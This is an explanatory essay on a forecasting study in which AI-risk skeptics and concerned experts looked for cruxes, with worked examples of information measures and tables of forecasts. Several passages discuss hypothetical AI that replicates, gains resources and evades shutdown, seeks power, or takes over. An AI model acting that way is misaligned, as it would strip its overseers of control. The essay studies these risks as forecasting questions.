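One could average the sizes of these two changes, which gives about 5.6 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues preferred a logarithmic measure because many skeptics gave very low probabilities, and a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often seemed more significant than a move from 15% to 18%. Their measure comes from the log score, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better, so a forecaster who gave the actual outcome 90% scores about −0.05, while one who gave it 50% scores about −0.30.

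Suppose C happens and 28% is now the right forecast. Alice will score better on average with 28% than if she had stayed at 20%. The expected improvement is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts:

0.28 × log10(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log10(0.72/0.80) ≈ 0.0080

The same calculation for her fall to 15.7% gives about 0.0027. VOI weights the two improvements by how likely she thinks each case is:

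VOI = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

Statisticians call this quantity the mutual information of U and C. It is symmetrical, so Alice would learn as much about U from the answer to C as about C from the answer to U. It therefore measures how closely her beliefs about the two are connected, not whether one causes the other. For example, a forecaster might say that new AI regulation would make her more worried even though she thinks regulation helps, because governments might pass it only after AI had become frightening.

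The best possible question is U itself, since its answer would take Alice to 0% or 100%. It would be worth 0.217 on the same scale, so the question about replication, at 0.0045, achieves 2.08% of the maximum. The share is low because, although news about replication would move her by eight points or by four, it would still leave her very unsure whether a catastrophe was coming.

Scoring each move as a percent of maximum matters more than using a logarithmic scale. On the logarithmic scale, a move from 15% to 18% still counts for almost nine times as much as a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues wanted the second move to count for more. The order reverses only when we divide each figure by the most that person could learn. The skeptic's move from 0.1% to 0.2% is then worth 4.9% of her maximum, and the other person's move is worth 0.8% of theirs.

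But a skeptic's maximum is very small, so a question can achieve a large share of it while hardly changing her estimate in percentage points. Suppose a skeptic whose estimate is 1% gives an event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.4% if it happened and to 0.4% if it didn't. That question achieves about 9.5% of her maximum, more than four times the share that Alice's question achieves for Alice, although Alice's estimate would move further. *CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well language models find informative questions, notes that such measures can rank the same questions differently.

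### How much change can a skeptic expect?

A skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently believe they have more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast to 1% or higher.

To see why, imagine 10,000 futures that she considers equally likely. Her forecast of 0.1% means that a catastrophe happens in 10 of them. Suppose she also thinks that in 2,000 of these futures, the news by 2030 will justify a forecast of 1%. A catastrophe must then happen in 20 of those 2,000, but she has already said that it happens in only 10. She can expect to reach 1% in at most 1,000 futures, and only if a catastrophe happens in none of the other 9,000.

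More generally, let p be her present forecast, and let q be the chance she gives to later holding a forecast of t or higher. Her present forecast is the average of her possible later ones, and none of those can be below zero, so:

p ≥ q × t, and therefore q ≤ p/t

With p at 0.1% and t at 1%, q is at most 10%. If her probability would still be 0.05% after nothing alarming happened, the limit falls to about 5%.

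One skeptic in the study, who had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.000001%, ran into this problem. The participant said on a call that events over the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing the forecast, almost certainly upwards. The participant then realized that the forecast might already be too low, and raised it tenfold.

The concerned have much more room to change their minds than skeptics do. Someone who puts the risk at 20% can consistently give an 80% chance that her estimate will fall to 10%, as long as she gives a 20% chance that it will rise to 60%. So a skeptic who expects the two sides to converge will mostly expect the concerned to lower their estimates.

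A concerned person may not share that expectation, because she may think alarming events are much more likely than the skeptic does. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each event. For the autonomous replication question, which asks whether evaluators will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown, the skeptics' median VOI rose about 120-fold. A difference like this lets one side bet that the other will be more surprised than it expects to be.

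The limit means that a skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% should expect the answers to most near-term questions to change it only slightly. It doesn't show that 0.1% is correct. If her forecast is badly wrong, events may change it much more than she expects.

### Red flags and cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues reserve "crux" for a question where a person should, on average, learn a lot from the answer. How much she should expect to learn depends on both how likely the event in question is and how much it would change her mind. People often use the word more loosely, for any event that would alarm them if it happened, however unlikely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag, and call one that would be very reassuring a green flag.

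One of their red flags is a pair of AI disasters within three years. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or cause $1 billion of damage, and the second would be at least ten times as bad on one of the two measures. If this happened, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median skeptic gave it only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030.

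For a skeptic with exactly these numbers, the question achieves about 0.7% of the maximum. A question about a less dramatic event, which she gives a 20% chance and which would raise her forecast only to 0.3%, achieves about 4.8%, or seven times as much. Her forecast would triple if that event happened and halve to 0.05% if it didn't, so she would learn something either way. She would learn almost nothing if the disasters didn't happen, because she never expected them.

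Even an event that would make catastrophe certain can be a poor crux if it is unlikely. If Alice put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of such an event at 1%, learning whether the event happened would give her, on average, only 3.3% of the maximum information she could gain about catastrophe.

Cruxes are a better guide to what to investigate, since an investigation will probably find that a red flag has not happened. But red flags are useful for deciding in advance what should count as an emergency. A government could decide now how it would respond to the pair of disasters, and it would lose little if they never happened. Writing down the response would also make it harder for anyone to explain the disasters away, as Kahneman and Treisman explained away each other's results.

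### How far would two people converge?

Two people can both learn a lot from an event without ending up any closer together. VOD therefore compares their disagreement before and after they know the answer. If their forecasts for U are a and b, the disagreement between them is:

D = (a − b) × [log10 odds(a) − log10 odds(b)]

D is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences. The first is how much the first person would gain in log score by adopting the second person's forecast, if the second person is right. The second is the same quantity with the two people swapped. VOD is the current D minus the average D after the answer to C is known. C is a convergent crux if VOD is positive and a divergent crux if it is negative.

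To average the two outcomes, we need a single probability for C, but the two people may disagree about that too. Rosenberg and colleagues convert each person's probability into odds, multiply the two odds together and take the square root (the geometric mean).

In one of their examples, a believer is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% whether or not it arrives. A doubter gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% if it arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't, so his overall forecast of catastrophe is 1%. Their disagreement, D, is now about 1.28. If AGI arrives, both will forecast 60% and D will fall to zero. If it doesn't, the believer will stay at 60%, the doubter will drop to 0.4%, and D will rise to about 1.5.

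Their odds on its arrival are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the geometric mean is even odds, or 50%. The average D afterwards is about 0.77, and VOD is about 0.52. That is about 40% of the maximum, which a perfect question would reach by removing all of the disagreement.

Nobody in the study found a question that good for a typical pair. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the autonomous replication question for two participants they call Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who is concerned. Blake and Yael had the median percent of maximum VOD among the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

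Blake gave a yes a 15% chance, and Yael gave it 31.5%. As odds, these are about 0.176 and 0.460. Their geometric mean is about 0.285, or a probability of 22.17%.

| | Blake's forecast of catastrophe | Yael's forecast of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.4928 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.6961 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.4010 |
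| Average after the answer | | | 21.7 | 0.4664 |

The average D is 5.35% lower than the present one. A yes would make both more worried, but it would raise Yael's forecast much more than Blake's and widen the gap. The expected convergence comes entirely from a no, which would lower Yael's forecast by 3.5 points and hardly change Blake's.

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate an expected gap of 21.48 points by taking 5.35% off the present gap of 22.7. But the 5.35% is a reduction in D, not in percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, which is roughly one point, or 4.6%, below the present gap. By either method, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

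### Why they must disagree about the event

The 5.35% also depends on a probability of a yes that neither Blake nor Yael holds. If we use Blake's 15%, the expected reduction in disagreement is about 9.6%. If we use Yael's 31.5%, the disagreement is expected to grow by about 0.2%.

This happens because people whose beliefs are consistent can't expect their own forecasts to fall on average. By Yael's probabilities, Yael's later forecast averages 22.9%, the same as now, and Blake's barely moves. Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, so Blake expects Yael's later forecast to average about 21.1%. The 5.35% is a compromise between Blake, the skeptic, who expects some convergence, and Yael, the concerned participant, who expects none.

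More generally, if two people give C the same probability, they cannot expect its answer to bring them closer together. Each person's later forecasts must average out to their current forecast, so the average gap afterwards cannot be smaller than the gap now. The same is true of D, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is jointly convex.

For example, suppose a concerned forecaster at 20% and a skeptic at 1% both give an event a 50% chance. If it happens, they move to 30% and 1.5%, and if it doesn't, they move to 10% and 0.5%. The gap between them is 19 points now and will be 28.5 or 9.5 points afterwards, which also averages 19. But their disagreement as measured by D should grow by about 2%. The event is therefore a slightly divergent crux, even though they agree completely about how likely it is and which way it should move them.

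To expect convergence, then, they must disagree about how likely C is, which means the likelihood ratio between their views must differ from 1. For Blake and Yael, a yes would favour Yael's view by 2.1 to 1, and a no would favour Blake's by about 1.2 to 1. An observer who started with even odds on the two views would give Yael's view 68% after a yes and 45% after a no.

But a large likelihood ratio is not enough. If both people think the event is unrelated to catastrophe, neither would change their forecast for U, so VOD is zero however sharply they disagree about the event.

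### Can we trust the answers?

Both measures rely on people's forecasts of what they would think in situations that have not happened. Participants said how likely C was and what they would think if it happened, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated what they would think if it did not, as in Alice's case. When C is likely, a small change in the stated answer can greatly change the calculated one. Suppose Alice puts catastrophe at 20% and C at 80%. If she says she would move to 22% after C, the calculation puts her at 12% without it; if she says 24%, it puts her at 4%. She may not have thought about the case without C, and might reject either number if she saw it.

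Some sets of answers imply an impossible forecast. If a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% gives an event a 20% chance and says it would raise her forecast to 1%, her forecast without the event would have to be negative. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to fix such contradictions and discarded the six sets of answers, out of 647, that remained inconsistent. They also discarded seven that implied a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% if the event did not happen. Together these were only 2% of the total, so most participants were at least consistent. But people produce a negative forecast only by saying that an event is both fairly likely and alarming, so some of the discarded answers may have come from people with unusually strong cruxes.

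Two people may also picture different events when they answer the same question. If the question is about an AI that resists being shut down, a concerned participant may imagine one that holds out against a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines a harmless program that meets the criteria on a technicality. Their answers will then suggest that they disagree about what the event would mean, even though they might react the same way if they saw the same event happen.

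Spending more time on a question can also change the answers. The concerned participants started with a median forecast of catastrophe of 25%. When they spent about ten minutes on the pair of AI disasters, their median forecast if it happened rose to 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median instead fell to 17%, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

There is also some evidence that people misjudge what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would not affect their forecasts much. But during the two months of the study, governments and the public began to take AI risk more seriously, and three participants gave this as their reason for lowering their forecasts, one of them from 60% to 30%. This suggests that the measures can miss things that affect people's forecasts, though it is not a direct contradiction, because general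 political attention is different from a particular policy.

The rankings of questions are also uncertain because each group had only 11 people. To measure this uncertainty, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and ranked the questions again. A few of the concerned group's best questions stayed near the top every time, but much of the skeptics' ranking seemed due to chance.

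### Several answers at once

By 2030, people will know the answers to dozens of these questions. But the study asked about each one separately, so we cannot just add up their values. If two questions always have the same answer, the second adds no information once we know the answer to the first.

Two questions can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI will gain a dangerous ability and an independent 20% chance that developers will fail to contain their systems. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% if both happen and 10% otherwise, or 12% overall. Each question alone is worth about 1.8% of her maximum, but the two together are worth about 7.6%.

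The best single question is worth about 5%, but everything we learn by 2030 could together be worth much more. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how participants would react to several surprises at once. To find out, they would have had to ask about combinations of events, and even ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers.

### What a single probability can hide

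A probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at one third, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, so the evidence for a star supports a confidence of only one sixth. You have ruled out only two sides, so the other four could have stars, or four sixths of the die. Lohn calls the one sixth Belief and the four sixths Plausibility, and the difference between them is ignorance.

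He applies this to the concerned group's initial forecast of 25%. It could mean that the evidence gives 25% support to catastrophe and 75% to safety, or that it gives 0.1% to catastrophe and 0.3% to safety, with the remaining 99.6% being ignorance. Both give the same probability, since catastrophe gets a quarter of whatever support there is, but they describe very different states of knowledge.

If both camps are mostly ignorant, their disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Suppose each is 90% ignorant and divides the other 10% in line with its forecast. A concerned person who forecasts a 25% chance of catastrophe then has a Belief in catastrophe of 2.5% and a Plausibility of 92.5%. A skeptic who forecasts 0.1% has a Belief of 0.01% and a Plausibility of about 90%. The gap between them shrinks from about 25 percentage points to about 2.5 on either measure. This is only an illustration,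 because nobody asked the participants how ignorant they were, although many said their forecasts were very speculative.

Lohn proposes also asking forecasters how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is. VOI already captures some of this, because a person who knows little should expect new evidence to move her further, and her forecasts of what she would think after C should reflect that. But a skeptic can use ignorance to defend a very low forecast only up to a point. If she knows so little that she would not be surprised to be at 1% in a few years, the limit on expected change applies to her too, and her forecast should already be higher than 0.1%.

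## What did skeptics and concerned experts find when they searched for cruxes together?

In a study run by Rosenberg and colleagues, 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for cruxes. Learning the answer to the best question they found should remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. The report came out in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

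They considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments. They might expect different things from AI by 2030, or they might roughly agree about 2030 but disagree about what happens later. Or they might disagree about something more general than AI, such as how far to trust a long theoretical argument.

### How the study worked

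The skeptics all came from the 2022 tournament. Each had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people who would probably put the risk above 10% and could explain that view clearly. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

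Everyone forecast the same event. A collapse short of extinction counted as an existential catastrophe only if world output fell below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population fell below one million before 2100, and stayed there for at least a million years.

Before the discussions, the skeptics read essays on AI risk, including a series by Holden Karnofsky. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, and the groups also argued on an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

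The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The researchers then wrote four questions more carefully and asked participants to think about each for about an hour. Three concern events by 2030, and the fourth economic growth by 2070.

### How far did the groups move?

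The two groups' median forecasts of catastrophe converged slightly. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. When measured by averages, only the concerned group moved toward the other, from 28.4% to 23.8%. The skeptics' average also fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Fifteen of the 22 participants, or about two thirds, changed their forecasts, not counting a skeptic who only corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, while five skeptics raised theirs and four lowered them. By comparison, only about a third of the scholars surveyed by Isch and colleagues said that beliefs had shifted in their own adversarial collaborations. The comparison is loose, since a scholar would probably not report a change from 21% to 18% as a shift in belief.

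The arguments caused only some of these changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because political and public attention to AI risk was growing. One of the three said it also mattered that they had thought harder about regulation, which their original forecast had left out. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that would not meet the study's definition, and so may have been no less worried than before. The sixth gave no reason.

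### Did they understand each other?

Some readers of the tournament's results had blamed the lack of agreement on shallow discussion. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking participants at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave similar lists. Both thought the best arguments for low risk were that many things would have to go wrong, that it is hard to kill everyone, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. For high risk, both mentioned the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and the pressure on companies to be careless.

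The lists did not match perfectly. A reader commenting on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the skeptics had left out an argument at the top of the concerned group's list. It holds that survival also requires many things to go right. Leaving it out would be a serious omission if most of the concerned group relied on it, because it directly answers the skeptics' main argument. But Rosenberg and colleagues attribute it to only one person.

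Seven skeptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some participants still felt that the other side misunderstood them. Someone can repeat an argument accurately without understanding why others find it convincing, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

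Still, lack of engagement is a much weaker explanation here than it was for the tournament, where participants had to divide their time among 59 questions. These skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on one subject, with help from specialists, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points.

### What would change their minds by 2030?

The table below shows some of the questions. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the concerned group's median and the second is the skeptics'. "Risk" means the forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100. The last column is for the median pair, and a negative figure there marks a divergent crux.

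| Event by 2030, unless stated | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Percent of maximum VOI | Percent of maximum VOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1.0% | 22.8% / 0.10% | 1.35% / 0.90% | 5.35% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.30% | 23.1% / 0.10% | 0.06% / 0.00% | 1.43% |
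| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% | 2.04% / 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1.0% | 16.7% / 0.02% | 0.43% / 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0.00% | −10.33% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% | 1.51% / 0.01% | −1.95% |
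| Superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 25% / 0.19% | 0.00% / 0.45% | 0.00% |
| US economy grows by 4% a year on average | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.09% |
| US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | 21% / 0.10% | 0.00% / 0.00% | −0.03% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in a year before 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.50% | 19.8% / 0.10% | 8.93% / 0.02% | −5.34% |

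Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person, and its numbers may not be consistent with each other. With 11 people in a group, a median can also depend on a single answer. The skeptics' best result, 1.15%, is the answer of a participant the researchers call Gus.

For events by 2030, each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned experts, it was whether alignment researchers, who work on making AI share human goals, would become less worried, and for the skeptics, whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this probably reflects more than conformity, since people whose judgment you trust will probably have learned something important if they have changed their minds by 2030.

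The skeptics' answers about superforecasters suggest that they expect warning signs before a catastrophe. A skeptic who held all three of the group's median views would give a 5% chance that superforecasters will become worried by 2030. Her own forecast of catastrophe would be 1% if they did and 0.02% if they did not. Her overall forecast would then be about 0.07%, with more than 70% of it coming from futures in which superforecasters are worried by 2030. If they were not worried by then, she would think catastrophe much less likely than she does now.

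But a question like this is not much use for settling an argument. People learn from the answer that somebody they trust has found a reason to change their mind, without learning what the reason is. Nobody can investigate it today, either.

The two groups' other top questions had little in common. The concerned group's questions were mostly about alignment and dangerous AI abilities, along with war between major powers. The skeptics' questions were about lethal technologies, AI swaying an election without human direction, and developers having to shut down an AI that was seeking power. These topics fit the skeptics' reasons for doubt, since many of them thought it would be hard to kill everyone and did not expect AI to seek power by default.

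The concerned group's median forecast would fall to 8% if a language model existed by 2030 that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed. The question also required a theoretical demonstration that the model was reliable. Several in the group explained that they did not much care about descriptions of violence, but they thought nobody could provide such a demonstration without understanding language models far better than anyone did in 2023.

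### Why the replication question came first

The strongest convergent crux was the question about autonomous replication. It refers to findings by ARC Evals, now called METR, but a similar group's findings would also count. Participants answered a ten-minute version and an hour-long version. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, one of these versions was the question that should reduce their disagreement most. The next best question, on whether AI would write and deploy new AI software by itself, came first for only seven pairs.

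The replication question did well because a yes would require a demonstration. Many skeptics said theoretical arguments that AI would seek power did not move them, but they would take notice if researchers showed it happening. After a yes, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The groups also disagreed sharply about how likely a yes was. By their median estimates, a yes would favour the concerned group's view by 25 to 1, so an observer who began at even odds between the two views would become 96% confident in the concerned group's view.

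Yet, as with Blake and Yael, the question would narrow the disagreement mainly because a "no" would reassure the concerned participants. Their median forecast would fall from 25% to about 22.8%, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. For an observer who thought the two sides equally likely to be right, a "no" would be fairly weak evidence, favouring the skeptics by about 1.3 to 1.

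The concerned group disagreed about whether a yes would be bad news. Rosenberg and colleagues write that nearly all participants would become more worried, but the answers they quote from the concerned group are more mixed, and that group's median forecast stayed at 25% after a yes. One participant would raise their forecast by ten percentage points because powerful AI would probably arrive sooner. Another would be slightly less worried, since finding these abilities by 2030 would show that evaluators were doing their job. Others expected governments to respond but did not know whether this would outweigh having less time to prepare.

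One skeptic, given the pseudonym James, argued that a yes might not mean much, because an AI could meet each condition by a narrow margin without ever having escaped or harmed anyone. People would probably then respond by strengthening their safeguards.

Part of the gap between 25% and 1% may also come from different readings of the question. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what an AI must do to avoid being deactivated. It might only need to run copies of itself with several cloud providers, so that the remaining copies could replace any that somebody shut down. Or it might need to break into secure private computing centres, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. Someone could reasonably think the first likely and the second unlikely.

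The question with the second-highest absolute VOD was whether the computing needed to match the best AI on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. Most participants thought this could happen only if AI was improving itself. Christiano and Yudkowsky had come close to betting on a milder version of this, a sudden improvement in algorithms. As with the replication question, most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group becoming less worried if the drop doesn't happen.

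### The question that drives them apart

The strongest divergent crux was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) will say by 2030 that their probability of an AI catastrophe has halved. This was also the concerned group's most informative question about events by 2030.

The median pair for this question was Riley, who is concerned, and Claire, a skeptic. Riley put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the chance that the researchers would become calmer at 20%. Riley's risk estimate would fall to 15% if they did, which implies a rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire put the risk at 0.0000001% and would not change that estimate either way. The gap between Riley and Claire would halve if the researchers became calmer, but Claire gave this only a 1% chance, and the combined probability for the pair is a little under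 5%. The most likely result is that the researchers stay worried, Riley becomes more worried, and the gap grows. Overall, their disagreement should increase by 10.33%.

Almost all of that increase depends on Claire's 1%. If we use Riley's 20% instead, their disagreement should grow by only about 0.3%. So the question divides them mainly because Claire expects alignment researchers to remain worried and sees no reason to care if they do. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would not have changed their forecasts either way. Gus said if these researchers' arguments did not convince him now, a change in their opinions might not convince him later, though it would depend on their reasons.

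This position is reasonable, because someone who thinks an expert's method is unsound should not start trusting the expert when the method gives a different answer. But it leaves the two groups without an authority they both trust. The concerned were somewhat more willing to learn from the other side's experts. For the median concerned participant, superforecasters' opinions had 0.43% of the maximum value, while alignment researchers' opinions had no value for the median skeptic.

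The proposed solution to alignment shows the same problem. It would cut the median concerned forecast from 25% to 2% but leave the median skeptic's unchanged. Experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution was sound, so skeptics could more easily ignore a favorable verdict. Both groups also gave such a verdict a 5% chance, so two people with these median views could not expect their forecasts to converge.

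### Growth, testing and other questions that changed nothing

For six questions, the median value of information (VOI) about catastrophe was zero in each group. Because VOI cannot be negative, this means at least half of the people who answered in each group said their forecast would stay the same whatever happened.

One of these questions asked whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, though people often treat faster growth as an early sign of powerful AI. Some noted that the United States had grown at about this rate in the late 1990s without AI. One thought large economic gains might show either that AI was becoming more dangerous or that people controlled it well enough to use it.

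More surprisingly, most participants thought the question about mandatory testing was uninformative about catastrophe, even though the groups disagreed widely about the answer. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the United States would require tests before developers deploy AI systems, and the median skeptic gave 10%. The question would have made an excellent bet, because introducing the requirement would favour the concerned group's forecasts by 8 to 1, and not introducing it would favour the skeptics' by 4.5 to 1.

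Participants spent only ten minutes on this question and did not explain their answers in detail. One possible reason for their answers is that a testing requirement could be evidence of either lower or higher risk, since testing could make AI safer but a government might require it only because AI had become alarming.

Two other questions, both about instrumental convergence, probably failed because of their wording. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups considered this idea important, but one question asked only for four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it, which a concerned participant thought would be easy to produce. Another participant said that everything depended on who was judging. The replication question, which tests something similar, did much better because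 it describes abilities that would worry people.

The skeptics did not generally expect slow AI progress. They gave slightly higher probabilities than the concerned experts on questions about AI coding (70% against 65%) and AI solving new mathematical problems (20% against 10%). They were more doubtful about robotics and about AI building other AI. Evidence that AI can program or do mathematics would therefore not contradict most of these skeptics, and neither question had any informational value for the median skeptic.

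### What they expect after 2030

The groups also forecast whether world economic growth would exceed 15% by 2070, a far more dramatic event than 4% growth in America. The concerned participants gave probabilities from 15% to 75% and the skeptics from 0.1% to 11.2%, so the two ranges did not overlap.

But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. Within the concerned group, five would become more worried and six less. Some thought that AI able to transform the economy would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Others reasoned that if humanity got through a year like that, people must have learned to control the AI responsible. The bet between MacAskill and Moll is on a similar event, so a win for either side would be ambiguous in the same way.

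Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median skeptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, but the skeptics' was 2450, and three skeptics said it would never happen.

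It may seem strange to expect such capable AI by 2100 and then wait another 350 years for it to take over. The skeptics gave several reasons:

- The remaining 5% of tasks could include many important ones that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars.
- Robots may improve much more slowly than software, and an AI would need physical abilities to gain control over resources.
- AI may run out of useful data to learn from.
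- People may decide not to use powerful AI widely, or may find it too expensive.

The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what people will do with powerful AI.

The two groups also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, AI halving the population, and AI making people very unhappy on average. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were fairly similar.

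| Chance of at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Total over a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows are separate medians, so they do not add up exactly to the totals.)

Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods and about a broader set of harms. That is true of the thousand-year totals, but for outcomes before 2100 it depends on how one measures disagreement. The concerned group's final forecast was more than 160 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe, but less than five times the skeptics' for the broader set. In percentage points, however, the gap is larger for the broader set, at about 27 compared with about 20 for existential catastrophe.

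There is also a practical disagreement about when the danger would come, which can't be seen in the thousand-year totals. Someone who expects it before 2100 has reason to act now, while someone who expects it after 2200 might prefer to leave the problem to people who will know far more. Nobody has a record of forecasting events centuries ahead, so the skeptics' 20% for the period after 2200 may reflect little more than uncertainty.

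"Skeptic" is a misleading name for some of these people. Several described themselves as worried about AI and thought a 1% risk was high. One said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

### A disagreement about more than AI?

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups began from different assumptions about how the world works. The skeptics tended to think that the world changes slowly, so anything as sudden as extinction is unlikely. The concerned experts tended to start from what happened to other species when humans arrived, including the large mammals that died out on most continents. They thought that if AI becomes much more capable than people, humanity could expect something similar.

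The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary objected that this might not be a general difference in outlook. If the concerned trust such arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The study discussed only AI, so it cannot show whether they trust such arguments on other subjects too.

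Another reader suggested that the concerned experts had little choice but to make long arguments. Nobody has ever built an AI more capable than humanity, so anyone who expects one to be dangerous must explain why the future will differ from the past, while a skeptic can point to the past. This seems to explain why the two sides argue differently. But as a third reader replied, it doesn't make the long arguments more reliable, and most long arguments about the future turn out to be wrong.

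Personality might also explain some of the disagreement. The skeptics spent more time on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more emails, so the Forecasting Research Institute wondered whether they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. A reader added that the concerned might be more anxious, and that stable traits like these could explain why people agreed about 2030, disagreed about 2100 and did not change their minds in eight weeks. However, nobody gave the participants a personality test. The skeptics may have been more diligent because most of them were experienced forecasters who were used to this kind of work.

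### Why were the cruxes so weak?

Part of the explanation is that 2030 is a long way from 2100. Someone who expects AI to take over in 2045 may see little by 2030 that settles the matter, and someone who expects it in 2450 should see even less. The concerned group's answers support this. The question about growth by 2070 was worth 8.93% of the maximum to their median member, more than three times as much as any question about 2030. But it was worth almost nothing to the median skeptic, and its answer should move the typical pair further apart, so a later deadline does not help if people disagree about what the event would mean.

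The skeptics' low forecasts also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. The researchers acknowledge that there may be better questions that nobody in the study thought of. Participants had only ten minutes for most of the questions they considered.

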